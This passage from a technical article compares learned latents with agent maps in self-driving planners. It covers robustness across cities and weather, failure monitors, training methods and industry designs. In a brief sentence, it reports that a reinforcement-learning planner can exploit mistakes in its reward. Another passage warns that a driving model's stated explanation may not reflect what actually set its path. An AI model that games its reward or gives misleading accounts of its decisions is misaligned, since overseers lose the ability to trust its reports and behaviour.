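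The paper's figures for this version are also inconsistent. The main table gives in-city errors of 0.79 m for Boston and 2.50 m for Singapore, but the supplement gives 1.38 m and 4.52 m. The supervised encoder's collision ratio differs slightly too, at 19.43 in the abstract and 19.34 in the table. Naeinian and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the test city's images from pretraining. If they included them, the encoder had already processed images of Singapore, although the planner had never trained on driving there.

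A ratio near 1 can also be misleading, because a planner that is inaccurate in the city where it was trained has little accuracy to lose in a new one. DINOv2, another self-supervised method, has a ratio of 1.03 from Singapore to Boston, but only because its planner was already almost 4 m off in Singapore.

The ratios also compare two different test cities, and one may be harder than the other. Comparing planners trained in different cities on the same test scenes is safer. By this comparison, with the supervised encoder, training in the other city instead of the test city multiplies path error by 6.7 in Singapore and by 1.9 in Boston. The loss is still larger in Singapore, but the difference is smaller than that between the published ratios of 9.77 and 1.28. With the ImageNet version of I-JEPA in the table, the loss is larger in Boston.

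All these planners learned from a small training set, with 2.1 hours of driving from Boston and 1.7 hours from Singapore. A planner trained on hundreds of hours from one city might still fail in another, but these results don't measure how badly.

Naeinian and colleagues also tested TransFuser and a camera-only version of it on NAVSIM, which has more data and four cities. Self-supervised pretraining on nuScenes images raised the camera-only version's average score in unfamiliar cities by about three to five points. With lidar, the gains were smaller and less consistent.

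When the camera-only planner was trained in Boston, one kind of pretraining raised its score from 67.9 to 74.0 in Las Vegas and from 50.0 to 55.8 in Pittsburgh. These gains are far smaller than the nuScenes result, but they are better evidence that pretraining helps. nuScenes has no recordings from either city, so the encoder can't have gained by seeing them beforehand.

### An exact agent map in four cities

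Karnchanachari and colleagues tested the same kind of move with an agent map. They trained UrbanDriver, which takes its map as a list, on nuPlan data from Las Vegas only. In closed-loop simulation with reactive traffic, it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore. The straight-line planner averaged 0.37 across all cities in the same simulator.

UrbanDriver received exact tracks and road maps in every city, so perception errors can't have caused the loss. It must come from roads and traffic that differ from those in Las Vegas, or from scenes that are harder for any planner.

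Karnchanachari and colleagues plausibly attribute the Singapore result to left-hand traffic. But that can't explain why UrbanDriver lost 44% of its score in Pittsburgh, where cars drive on the right, compared with 12% in Boston. They mention that Pittsburgh drivers have a local custom about who goes first in left turns. An agent map shows where the cars are but has no field for such a custom.

Comparing this result with the 9.77-fold rise in LAW's path error doesn't show that agent maps hold up better. Path error has no upper limit, while a score can't fall below zero. LAW's test was open-loop and UrbanDriver's was closed-loop. The amount of training data also differed, and LAW had to work from camera images.

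NAVSIM allows a somewhat closer comparison because it draws its scenes from nuPlan's recordings in the same four cities. The first two columns of scores below are for planners trained only in Las Vegas:

| Test city | UrbanDriver, exact agent map (0 to 1) | TransFuser, camera and lidar (PDMS) | TransFuser trained in all four cities (PDMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.57 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 67.0 | 81.4 |
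| Pittsburgh | 0.32 | 55.1 | 75.7 |
| Singapore | 0.18 | 45.3 | 59.9 |

Both planners did worst in Singapore and second worst in Pittsburgh. On average, UrbanDriver, which uses an agent map, lost 42% of its Las Vegas score in the other three cities. TransFuser, which uses a learned latent, lost 37%, although it had to perceive everything for itself.

These percentages are only a rough guide. NAVSIM doesn't test in closed loop, and its score includes different terms, so a 40% loss on one score isn't equivalent to a 40% loss on the other. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that an agent map protects a planner from a change of city.

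The last column shows that the Las Vegas planner's loss isn't entirely due to the move. Even after training in all four cities, TransFuser scored 28 points lower in Singapore than in Las Vegas. The Singapore scenes may be harder, and Singapore supplied only 5.8 of about 100 hours of training data. TransFuser trained only in Singapore scored 41.0 there, lower than the version trained on 73 hours from Las Vegas, so in this case the amount of training data mattered more than whether it came from the test city.

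On the same test scenes, TransFuser scored 14 points lower in Boston, 21 lower in Pittsburgh and 15 lower in Singapore when trained only in Las Vegas than when trained on all the cities. The drop was largest in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps to the right as it does in Las Vegas, which is further evidence that the driving side is only part of the problem. The nuPlan paper doesn't give city-by-city scores for an UrbanDriver trained on all the cities, so the same comparison isn't possible for the agent map.

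### When the test streets are also the training streets

In a city that nobody has mapped, a car can get the lanes for its agent map from online mapping, in which a network draws lane dividers, road edges and crossings from live sensor data. Researchers usually score the drawn map by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A drawn line counts as correct if it is within a set distance of a true one, with limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, and invented lines lower the score.

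In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) found a serious flaw in the usual tests, which often reuse locations from the training data. About 80% of nuScenes validation samples lie within 5 m of a training sample, because the cars drove the same streets repeatedly. In Argoverse 2, a dataset from six US cities, the figure is 45%. A network can therefore score well by recognising a building or sign and reproducing the map it learned for that spot.

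One network drew a side road that none of its cameras could see and a lane divider hidden behind trucks. It drew neither after Lilja and colleagues retrained it on streets separate from the test streets. They also gave another network, MapTRv2, four times as many training samples from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original test but by no more than 0.7 points when the training and test streets were separate.

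They then made new divisions of the data, with no shared streets or with whole areas held out. Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *MapLightning*, used the separate-street division for a newer network. These are the mAP scores:

| Network | Dataset | Original split | Separate streets | Separate areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTRv2 | nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| MapTRv2 | Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
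| MapLightning | nuScenes | 77.7 | 35.3 | – |
| MapLightning | Argoverse 2 | 78.0 | 63.3 | – |

On nuScenes, MapTRv2 lost almost two-thirds of its score when tested on new streets, even though most were in neighbourhoods much like those it had trained on. Three years later, the best network still loses more than half. The losses are smaller on Argoverse 2, which covers about 17 km² to nuScenes's 5 km². A wider variety of streets probably makes it harder for a network to rely on memory and easier for it to learn what lanes look like in general.

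In Argoverse 2, the "separate areas" are separate cities, and MapTRv2 loses another ten points when tested this way. The nuScenes split is milder because the training data always includes Boston and part of Singapore, and the test uses other districts of Singapore. The score of 21.4 therefore doesn't measure how well the network would map Singapore after training only in Boston.

These losses apply to an engineered representation, and the nuPlan test did not include them. A stored map avoids them, but only where a company has surveyed the streets. Object detection may hold up better, since Zheng and colleagues consider shared streets less of a problem for moving objects, which are rarely in the same place twice.

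A poor map may also matter less to later stages than its score suggests. Zheng and colleagues used the maps from several networks to predict where other road users would go. Replacing MapTRv2's map with MapLightning's raised the map score from 18.0 to 32.4 but reduced the error in the final predicted position by only about 5%, from 0.96 m to 0.91 m. The test covered only prediction, and a planner might depend more on the exact position of the kerb because it has to keep the car on the road.

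Shared streets also affect the cross-city results for LAW. The Boston data that Naeinian and colleagues used has 390 training and 77 validation scenes, the same numbers as the original nuScenes split. The 0.60 m error in Boston was therefore measured largely on streets the planner had already seen. Some of the nine-fold rise in Singapore might also appear on unfamiliar streets in Boston, but finding out how much would require testing on those streets.

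The same may be true of UrbanDriver's score in Las Vegas, since nuPlan's drivers followed regular routes between hotels and casinos. An exact agent map doesn't show what the buildings look like, but a planner could still memorise the shape of a junction.

### Snow and blank images

Weather tests usually alter recorded images, which lets researchers compare the same scenes with and without the change. *Don't Shake the Wheel* gives results for SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that also decodes boxes and lanes, in clear weather and in simulated snow. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) is useful here because a single network produces both the agent map and the plan:

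| SparseDrive output | Clear | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mAP, 0 to 100) | 41.8 | 14.0 |
| Road map (mAP, 0 to 100) | 55.1 | 22.3 |
| Path error (m) | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Detection scores fell by two-thirds and mapping scores by 60%. Path error rose by 39%, or 24 cm. The case for the agent map depends on perception still working in unfamiliar weather, and in this test it largely failed. A separate planner relying on these boxes and lanes would have received a badly degraded map.

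An average path error can hide a few serious mistakes, so the modest rise is not enough to show that the latent held up better in the snow than the map did. Suppose a planner's path is normally 0.60 m off, and snow makes it fail to detect a cyclist in one scene out of 100, where its path is 6 m off. Its average error rises only to about 0.65 m, although it may have hit the cyclist.

A test with missing images shows the same problem. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) removed camera views from an end-to-end planner called BridgeAD:

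| Images given to BridgeAD | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All cameras | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Front camera only | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Blank images | 2.76 | 1.83 |

Losing every view except the front one raised path error by 9 cm but more than doubled the collision rate. Even with blank images, fewer than 2% of the plans led to a collision, because most nuScenes scenes are easy. A planner can therefore lose much of its vision and still have a low collision rate on this dataset.

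In Singapore, LAW with its supervised encoder had about twice the path error that BridgeAD had with blank images, and more than three times the collision rate. The planners and test scenes differ, so this isn't a measured effect, but it suggests that LAW's problem in Singapore was more than a lack of useful information. The unfamiliar latents may have led the planning head to produce wrong paths, where a planner with no information would have produced something closer to average driving.

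Other weather tests also find that collisions rise much faster than path error. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that UniAD and VAD kept low path errors across six kinds of sensor corruption. But they reached 907.69% in extreme weather on the paper's relative measure of collisions, where values near 100% count as robust. Because collision rates without corruption are low, a nine-fold rise could still mean only a few collisions per 100 scenes.

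Differences in scoring make it hard to combine such results. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that UniAD has a path error of 1.18 m and a collision rate of 0.97% in snow. In clear weather, UniAD's path error is 1.03 m under one common scoring convention and 0.73 m under another. Snow therefore raised the path error by either 15% or 62%, depending on which convention the snow figure uses.

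Altered images also leave out some effects of bad weather, such as slippery roads. The human driver was recorded on a clear day, so a planner that sensibly slows down for simulated snow departs from the human's path and scores worse. A low path error may therefore mean that the planner ignored conditions in which it should have driven differently.

### Cameras with the wrong calibration

Zheng and colleagues tested how calibration errors affect a network with a BEV feature grid. They added random errors to each camera's recorded position and angle but left the images unchanged. On separate nuScenes streets, the largest angle errors reduced the network's map score from 26.7 to 12.8, and the largest position errors reduced it to 7.5. On Argoverse 2, the score fell from 53.1 to 28.4 with the largest angle errors and to 23.5 with the largest position errors.

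The network probably recognised the lane markings as well as before but put them in the wrong cells. This kind of error harms planners that use the grid directly and also those that use the agent map, because the map comes from the same grid and so its lanes are misplaced too.

MapLightning's score didn't change in this test because it doesn't use the calibration numbers, so a wrong number in a settings file can't affect it. It learns the relation between image and road entirely from training data. The test doesn't show what would happen if someone moved a camera. The images would then change, and engineers couldn't correct the network by entering a new camera position. They might have to retrain it.

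*FlowAD* (2026) applied similar errors to a whole planner. It multiplied the camera settings and the car's estimated position by random factors between 0.95 and 1.05. In separate tests, it added image noise or supplied slightly old frames. Its new planner held up better than SparseDrive, but both plan from learned latents, so the tests did not measure how an agent-map planner would cope.

### What a fair comparison would need

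None of these tests compares both representations on the same data and under the same shift, with real perception for each. Two older experiments come close. Renz and colleagues' comparison of PlanT with TransFuser included real perception but didn't change the surroundings. Müller and colleagues' truck experiment changed the surroundings, but only the engineered representation benefited from training on real photographs.

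A fair test would start with one image encoder, pretrained on the same pictures for both planners. One planner would receive the encoder's latent. The other would receive boxes and lanes decoded from that latent, including the usual confidence threshold. The two planning heads should be about the same size and train on the same drives. A third planner would receive the exact agent map, to separate perception errors from planning errors. Invented scores show how to read the result:

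| Planner's input | Familiar city | New city | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agent map | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Agent map from real perception | 85 | 55 | 30 |
| Learned latent | 86 | 51 | 35 |

In this example, new roads and traffic account for 20 points of the loss, and perception errors add another 10 for the agent map. The latent planner loses 5 points more than a planner with a realistic agent map, but 15 more than one given the exact map. Using the exact map, a privileged input, as the baseline would therefore triple the latent planner's apparent disadvantage.

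The researchers would need to repeat each training run several times, because five points could easily be chance. They would also need planners trained in the new city, to check whether its scenes are harder. In the familiar city, they should test on streets the planners weren't trained on, so that the result doesn't depend on memorised places. Both planners also have to drive well in the familiar city for their losses to mean much.

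An agent map's perception can learn from labelled images of cities where the team has no driving data. If the latent's encoder doesn't get the same labels, a better result for the agent map might only show that more data helps. But withholding them from both would remove one of the agent map's real advantages, so it would be best to run the test with and without these labels.

A team could test the change of city with nuPlan's existing sensor data, tracks and road maps. nuPlan has no heavy rain or night driving, so the weather test would need new recordings or a simulator in which bad weather makes the road slippery and slows other drivers.

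## Can a car notice a bad fit, and what makes a latent hold up better?

Until someone runs such a test, a company can't predict how much worse a planner will perform in a new city. But it can add a monitor, software that runs alongside the planner and raises an alarm when the plan is likely to be poor, so that the car can slow down or hand control to a person. Unlike a rule checker, a monitor doesn't need to identify which rule the plan would break. The company can also train the planner differently so that its performance drops less in unfamiliar surroundings.

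### How unusual is the latent?

A novelty score measures how much a latent differs from those seen in training. Engineers fit a density p to the latents from the training drives, so that p is high where latents are common and low where they are rare. On the road, the monitor computes the score, −log p(z), for each new latent z and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. If latents were single numbers that followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, a value of 0.5 would score 1.0 and a value of 4 would score 8.9. Real latents form many clusters, so engineers usually fit a mixture of dozens of bell-shaped densities.

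This method needs no examples of failure, but an unfamiliar input isn't always dangerous. In the earlier brick-wall example, the familiar clear-day values were 0 and 1, while a cyclist in the city without brick gave 0.60 on a clear day and 0.42 in fog. Both new values are about 0.4 from the nearest familiar one, so they get almost the same novelty score, even though the car brakes for the cyclist on the clear day and drives on in fog.

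A supervised failure probe is a small network trained to predict from the latent whether the planner's plan is bad. To get training data, engineers run the finished planner on recorded scenes and label each scene by whether the plan was bad. The probe can learn which unusual latent values matter, but only for kinds of failure that occur in its training data.

### Disagreement between planners

Another kind of monitor compares several networks trained for the same task. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) gave each network different starting weights and a different random sample of the driving data. Each network estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. The estimates tend to agree in familiar scenes, where the data constrain them, and to differ elsewhere, so their variance serves as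 the warning signal.

The planner can also use the disagreement to choose a path. These are invented log-likelihoods for the cyclist scene, where a value closer to zero means that the network considers the path more likely:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | −1 | −1 | −8 | −3.3 | −8 | 10.9 |
| Brake | −4 | −4 | −3 | −3.7 | −4 | 0.2 |

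A planner that averages the networks' estimates for each path holds its speed, while one that ranks each path by its lowest estimate brakes, because no network gives braking a very low likelihood.

Filos and colleagues trained planners in one CARLA town and tested them on road layouts that the town didn't have. These are the percentages of successful trips:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
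|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Several networks, average | 84 | 98 | 38 |
| Several networks, worst case | 87 | 88 | 42 |
| Another planner, exact bird's-eye view | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The last planner failed almost everywhere despite its privileged input, so exact information about the scene didn't protect it from an unfamiliar road layout. But its design differs from the others', so the table isn't a comparison of representations.

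Filos and colleagues tested the warning signal on 50 crashes for each planner, examining it four seconds before impact. Disagreement between networks was a useful warning, but a single network's likelihood was not. Disagreement can still fail if all the networks make the same mistake, as Cao and Bansal found with their simulated slippery zone. In another version, an expert driver takes over at the car's request when disagreement is high, and the car then learns from what the expert does. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, though this kind of learning can make a network lose earlier skills.

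### Does a monitor need the latent?

A latent contains far more detail than a planned path, so it might help a monitor detect signs of trouble. Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They compared three monitors for VAD. One received the 512-number planning latent, another received only the 24 numbers for the car's state, driving command and planned path, and the third received both. They ran a similar test on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lanes from camera images. In that test, the monitor without the latent received a description of the predicted lanes.

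They evaluated the monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed scene a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1.

| Failure to predict | Latent only | Without the latent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: average path error above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
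| VAD: plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| VAD: plan touches the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: average lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

The latent predicted large path errors well, but the 24 ordinary numbers did better. Adding the latent to those numbers gave no statistically significant gain, and the same was true for lanes.

The first result is partly circular because path error is the distance between the planned path and the human's, and the monitor without the latent receives the planned path. It can learn, for example, that a plan to cover 40 m leaves more room for a 2 m error than a plan to stay at a red light. Advani and colleagues therefore added failures that depend on the true positions of other road users or of the road edge, which the 24 numbers don't include. The latent still gave no clear advantage. But both monitors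 were much worse at predicting that the car would pass too close to someone, which matters more for safety than a difference from the human's path.

A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognising a difficult type of scene. The driving command alone predicted whether the car would head in the wrong direction with an AUROC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

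Novelty scores did worst on VAD. A score based on the front camera's features reached 0.500 for predicting a large path error or a collision, and one based on the BEV feature grid reached 0.526. On LaneSegNet, the novelty score for the BEV feature grid reached 0.729, so unfamiliar latents were associated with worse lane predictions there.

However, the audit used standard validation data, and most nuScenes validation scenes lie within 5 m of a training scene, so it doesn't show which monitor would work best under a strong shift. Suppose the planner fails to detect a cyclist in unfamiliar fog and holds 10 m/s. The car's state, command and path would all look like ordinary driving on an empty road, but the latent might still contain evidence of fog. A probe trained on clear days might not recognise that evidence, so the latent's advantage would also need testing. The Shifts dataset would suit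 such a test because its scenes cover different cities, times of day and weather, including snow. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses it to test monitors for networks that predict other road users' paths.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how common failures are, but an alarm's usefulness does. In the audit, 31% of VAD's plans had a large path error or a collision. At that rate, if a monitor caught 90% of failures and raised a false alarm in 10% of other scenes, about 80% of its alarms would be correct. If only one plan in 1,000 failed, fewer than 1% would be correct, and a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

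### When a car vanishes from the map

Engineers can check an agent map against simple physical facts. Suppose the map shows a car 20 m ahead in plain view, and a tenth of a second later the car is gone. A real car can't disappear, so the software can flag a perception fault and keep the last known position for a moment. It can also flag two vehicles that occupy the same space. These checks need no examples of failure, and they should work in any city because the physics doesn't change.

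The LaneSegNet audit provides some evidence for checks on named quantities. Its best monitor, which beat the one that used the latent, received 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, including their length, curvature, smoothness and consistency of width, and whether two lanes were near duplicates. However, the monitor had to learn from labelled errors, and the test counted only predicted lanes that matched a real one, so it didn't cover missed or invented lanes.

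In *Directional Pullback Regularization for Long-Horizon Rollout of Latent World Models*, Mishra, Moradipari and Ammar (2026) point out that an ordinary latent world model doesn't enforce the rule that a car can't slide directly sideways. Their training method uses a decoder to find which changes in the latent correspond to sideways motion, then penalises those changes. Engineers still have to convert the latent into named quantities to apply the rule.

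Plausibility checks can't detect a cyclist who was never in the map, or an error that looks reasonable. Guo and Su warn in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) that predictions of other road users' paths can remain plausible while their accuracy collapses, with no rise in the network's reported uncertainty. They monitor the prediction errors over time instead. If errors are usually about 0.5 m, a single error of 0.8 m means little, but twenty in a row suggest that something has changed. Their method has guarantees on how often it raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a change, but it can detect a shift only after the car has made some bad predictions.

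### Matching camera images to simple drawings

Training can make a latent less sensitive to appearance by giving it some of the properties of an agent map. *RAP* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) draws the labelled boxes and lanes from nuPlan as they would appear from the car's cameras. Vehicles and cyclists become coloured blocks on a black background, with no textures, shadows or weather.

An encoder processes each real image and the matching drawing. Training then moves the real image's features Fʳ towards the drawing's features Fˢ at each of N positions, while holding Fˢ fixed:

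L_spatial = (1/N) × Σ ‖Fʳⱼ − Fˢⱼ‖²

Two photographs of the same scene in different light have the same drawing, so this loss favours features that don't depend on the light. A second loss trains the encoder so that a classifier can't distinguish real images from drawings by their average features. Moving the real features towards those of the drawings gave a path error of 1.02 m, compared with 1.12 m for moving the drawings' features towards the real ones.

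The drawings can also give a camera planner examples of recovery, much as altered maps did for ChauffeurNet. Feng and colleagues added 8,500 drawings with the car moved off its recorded path. PDMS stayed at 92.5, but the score on NAVSIM's second version, which has a follow-up stage, rose from 32.5 to 36.9. The added drawings therefore helped the planner handle the shift caused by the car's own errors.

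The evidence for unfamiliar weather and cities is less direct. RAP's best planner reached a PDMS of 93.8, but NAVSIM tests it in the same cities and kinds of weather as its training data. The planner also uses a large pretrained image network, which may account for some of its accuracy.

#### The missing traffic signs

RAP's drawings include traffic lights but no stop signs or speed limits. Matching the features of real images to those of the drawings could therefore remove information the planner needs. Feng and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen, because the planner also trains on real images, where ignoring a sign would lead to a worse path. In two scenes they show, one with a "Keep Left" sign and one with an illuminated arrow on a truck, the planner chose the right path from the camera image but not from the drawing.

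In a project at Carnegie Mellon University, students edited stop signs, speed limits and school-zone signs into camera images and measured how far RAP's planned path moved. It moved no more than when they inserted a sign unrelated to traffic. The encoder's features changed visibly, so the students concluded that the planner fails to use information that the encoder records. That conclusion goes a little too far, since almost any visible edit would change the features.

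The project is stronger evidence than two selected scenes, because it changed the signs and left the rest of the image unchanged. But it doesn't show that the drawings caused the problem. The planner's scores during training come from PDMS, which has no term for stop signs, so a planner trained without drawings might ignore the signs too. Running the same test on such a planner would help find the cause.

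The students also inserted pedestrians into the road. At 3 m/s, RAP planned to stop in 49% of scenes, although it had room to stop in all of them. When they changed the input for the car's acceleration to −2 m/s², as if it were already braking, RAP planned to stop in 97%. This resembles the braking shortcut described earlier. Matching images to drawings doesn't remove the shortcut, because the planner receives the car's motion as a separate input.

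### Practising recovery in a latent world model

A latent world model can provide examples of recovery without drawing any new images. Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a method from NVIDIA that works in four steps:

1. The planner chooses steering and acceleration from the current latent.
2. The world model predicts the next latent from that choice and the preceding states.
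3. A loss measures how far the prediction is from the latent for the human's recorded drive.
4. The gradient passes back through the world model to the planner's earlier choices.

If the planner steers slightly too far left during training, the world model predicts a latent that represents a car to the left of where the human was. Training sometimes continues from this latent instead of the recorded one, so the planner has to act from a position the human was never in. The loss is lower if its next action brings the car back. The finished car doesn't need the world model, so this training adds no computing time on the road.

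In an unfamiliar CARLA town and new weather, the planner had a driving score of 70.0. MILE, an earlier planner that also used a latent world model, scored 61.1 after training on almost five times as many episodes. The newer planner had a pretrained image network, which may explain part of the gain and is a likely reason for its performance in new weather.

Popov and colleagues also compared their planner with one that had the same in-car design but was trained by plain imitation. The imitation planner did worse on several measures, which is more direct evidence that practising in latent space helps with the car's own errors. But each training episode lasted only 1.2 seconds, which left little time for a large error to develop.

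*DreamerAD* (2026) trains a planner by reinforcement learning on predicted latents, with rewards calculated from those latents. Such a planner can learn manoeuvres that don't appear in recordings of human driving. But it can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward or the predictions, as Li, Cao and colleagues suspected of DreamerV3.

### Adapting to another city

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, use familiar driving patterns to limit what a planner does with an unfamiliar latent. RoCA stores about 7,000 reference latents, each paired with a path from human driving and sorted into groups such as gentle left turns. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar examples, compares a new latent e with the references B in its group:

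path = group average + κ(e, B) κ(B)⁻¹ W

Here κ measures similarity, and W contains the differences between the reference paths and their average. If the new latent resembles a reference, the predicted path will be close to that reference's path. If it resembles none of them, κ(e, B) is close to zero, so the prediction falls back to the group's average and RoCA reports high uncertainty. The fallback is sensible only if RoCA has chosen the right group, since an average left turn would be dangerous on a straight road.

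During training, these predictions guide an ordinary planner, which can then run without the extra module. RoCA can also generate training paths for images from a new city where no human paths are available. Yasarla and colleagues trained two planners in Boston and tested them in Singapore, with these path errors and collision rates:

| Training | VAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Boston only | 1.25 m, 0.43% | 0.90 m, 0.17% |
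| Boston only, with RoCA | 1.18 m, 0.21% | 0.79 m, 0.15% |
| Singapore images added, with RoCA | 1.03 m, 0.19% | 0.71 m, 0.13% |
| Singapore images and human paths added | 1.19 m, 0.26% | 0.54 m, 0.11% |
| Singapore images and human paths added, with RoCA | 0.95 m, 0.18% | 0.49 m, 0.10% |

RoCA improved both planners without any data from Singapore. It halved VAD's collision rate, but that result is less certain than it looks because the full validation set has only about 6,000 samples, so a rate of 0.21% is at most about 13 samples. For SparseDrive, adding human paths from Singapore helped more than RoCA did without them.

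Even without RoCA, both planners had much lower errors in Singapore than the 5.86 m that Naeinian and colleagues reported for LAW. When VAD trained on both cities, its error on the full validation set was 0.91 m, so training only in Boston reduced its accuracy, but not catastrophically. The planners and scoring methods differ, but the comparison suggests that a nine-fold rise is not typical of planners that use latents.

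RoCA's uncertainty can also help a company decide which data to collect. When Yasarla and colleagues adapted SparseDrive to Singapore with 15% of the training data, choosing the most uncertain samples gave an error of 0.56 m, compared with 0.63 m for choosing samples at random.

On images altered to add motion blur, RoCA reduced SparseDrive's collision rate from 0.37% to 0.21% without any blurred training images. The low-light test is less informative because SparseDrive's path error before RoCA was 0.58 m, lower than the 0.65 m reported for ordinary images. The alteration may have been too mild, or the scoring may have differed.

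### Storing local habits in the map

None of these methods gives the planner reliable information about how people drive in a particular city, such as whether they yield late or merge aggressively. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically local-enhancement planner for large-scale autonomous driving*, store this information in the road map. A variational model encodes past drives from each location, and software summarises the resulting latents as a short vector. When the car arrives, it retrieves the vector and combines it with the current positions of road users and the road layout. The planner uses the same weights in every location.

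This makes the map partly engineered and partly learned. Engineers decide which stretch of road each vector belongs to, but they don't have to specify the local custom, such as who goes first in a left turn. Deng and colleagues report that the method gave safer and more comfortable driving than the comparison planners across several simulated regions in CARLA. It addresses differences in driving convention but doesn't help cameras work in fog. It could help a planner with an agent map as much as one with a learned latent.

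It also needs recordings from the region, so it can't help on the first day in a new city. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) tests whether, in that harder case, a car's location can be used to select or combine planners trained in other regions. But a city's location may be a poor guide to how people drive there. Pittsburgh is much closer to Boston than to Las Vegas, yet the planner trained in Boston had trouble there.

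## How do companies combine the two?

One way to combine the two representations is to store learned vectors in a road map. Companies that build cars for public roads usually have a learned planner propose a path, then check that path against named quantities. In Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored account of a September 2026 industry event, a PwC consultant describes combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judging situations as the mainstream approach to development. Companies differ in what passes between the learned and rule-based parts, and most public information about this comes from the companies themselves.

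### Waymo's embeddings and named objects

Waymo's system connects its components mainly through a learned latent. The company's December 2025 blog post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects, semantic attributes and embeddings (learned vectors). The other is a vision-language model that helps with rare situations. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, produces a detailed map and proposes paths for the car. During training, errors can pass back through all these parts.

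The vision-language model can supply information that an agent map has no field for. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead. The lanes past it may be free, so a list of boxes and lanes would show enough room to continue, but the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

Waymo describes three uses for the objects and the road graph, which records the lanes and how they connect. Software can use them to check a path while the car is driving. A simulator can run on this compact description of the scene and generate camera and lidar data from it, which makes testing cheaper. The objects and road graph also provide measurable feedback for reinforcement learning and for the Critic, a program that searches recorded drives for poor driving.

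In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks the paths that the learned model proposes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, calls this layer "AI-based" but also says that it checks paths against hard limits from physics and traffic law. Both can be true if, for example, a fixed formula calculates stopping distance from speeds that a neural network estimates. But a network could also learn to judge directly whether a path breaks a law, and then the limit would be only as reliable as the network's judgement. Thirumalai mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, which suggests that a network judges at least some of the limits directly.

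The validation layer may also share the planner's perception. The same decoder proposes paths and produces signals for validating them, and the first encoder produces both the objects and the embeddings. If that encoder misses a cyclist behind a van, the layer may miss the cyclist too.

Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has more experience operating driverless cars than most of its rivals, so its opinion deserves some weight. But the interview includes no test results, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with its head start.

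### Readable outputs at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla replaced its older planning code with an end-to-end system after finding it hard to write human values as rules, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. The article argues that people exaggerate how much Tesla differs from Waymo, whose researchers have also built a model, EMMA, that produces paths, objects and road-graph elements directly from camera data.

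Tesla's network takes in camera images, navigation maps and data on the car's own motion, Teslarati reported from a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI. According to the listing for his June keynote, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), the system uses no radar, lidar or high-definition maps. A navigation map gives the route but not the exact position of each lane.

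Tesla's engineers can still get a readable scene from the network. In a summary of one of Elluswamy's talks, Sawyer Merritt lists 3D occupancy, road boundaries, objects, signs and traffic lights among the network's possible outputs. Engineers can also ask the model in ordinary language why it made a decision. Merritt adds that these auxiliary predictions don't drive the car.

If that second-hand account is right, the outputs resemble the extra heads in PARA-Drive, and a correct box around the cyclist would not show why the car braked. An answer in ordinary language may not show this either, because a model can give a plausible reason that did not determine the path.

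Wayve, a London company, also trains its system end to end. In *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (Claims Journal, July 2026), Norihiko Shirouzu of Reuters reports that the software produces a "safety map" of the traffic situation and identifies safe paths. Shirouzu doesn't explain how Wayve makes the map or whether it can override the planner. If the map comes from the planner's own latent, it is no more independent of the planner than an auxiliary decoder's output is.

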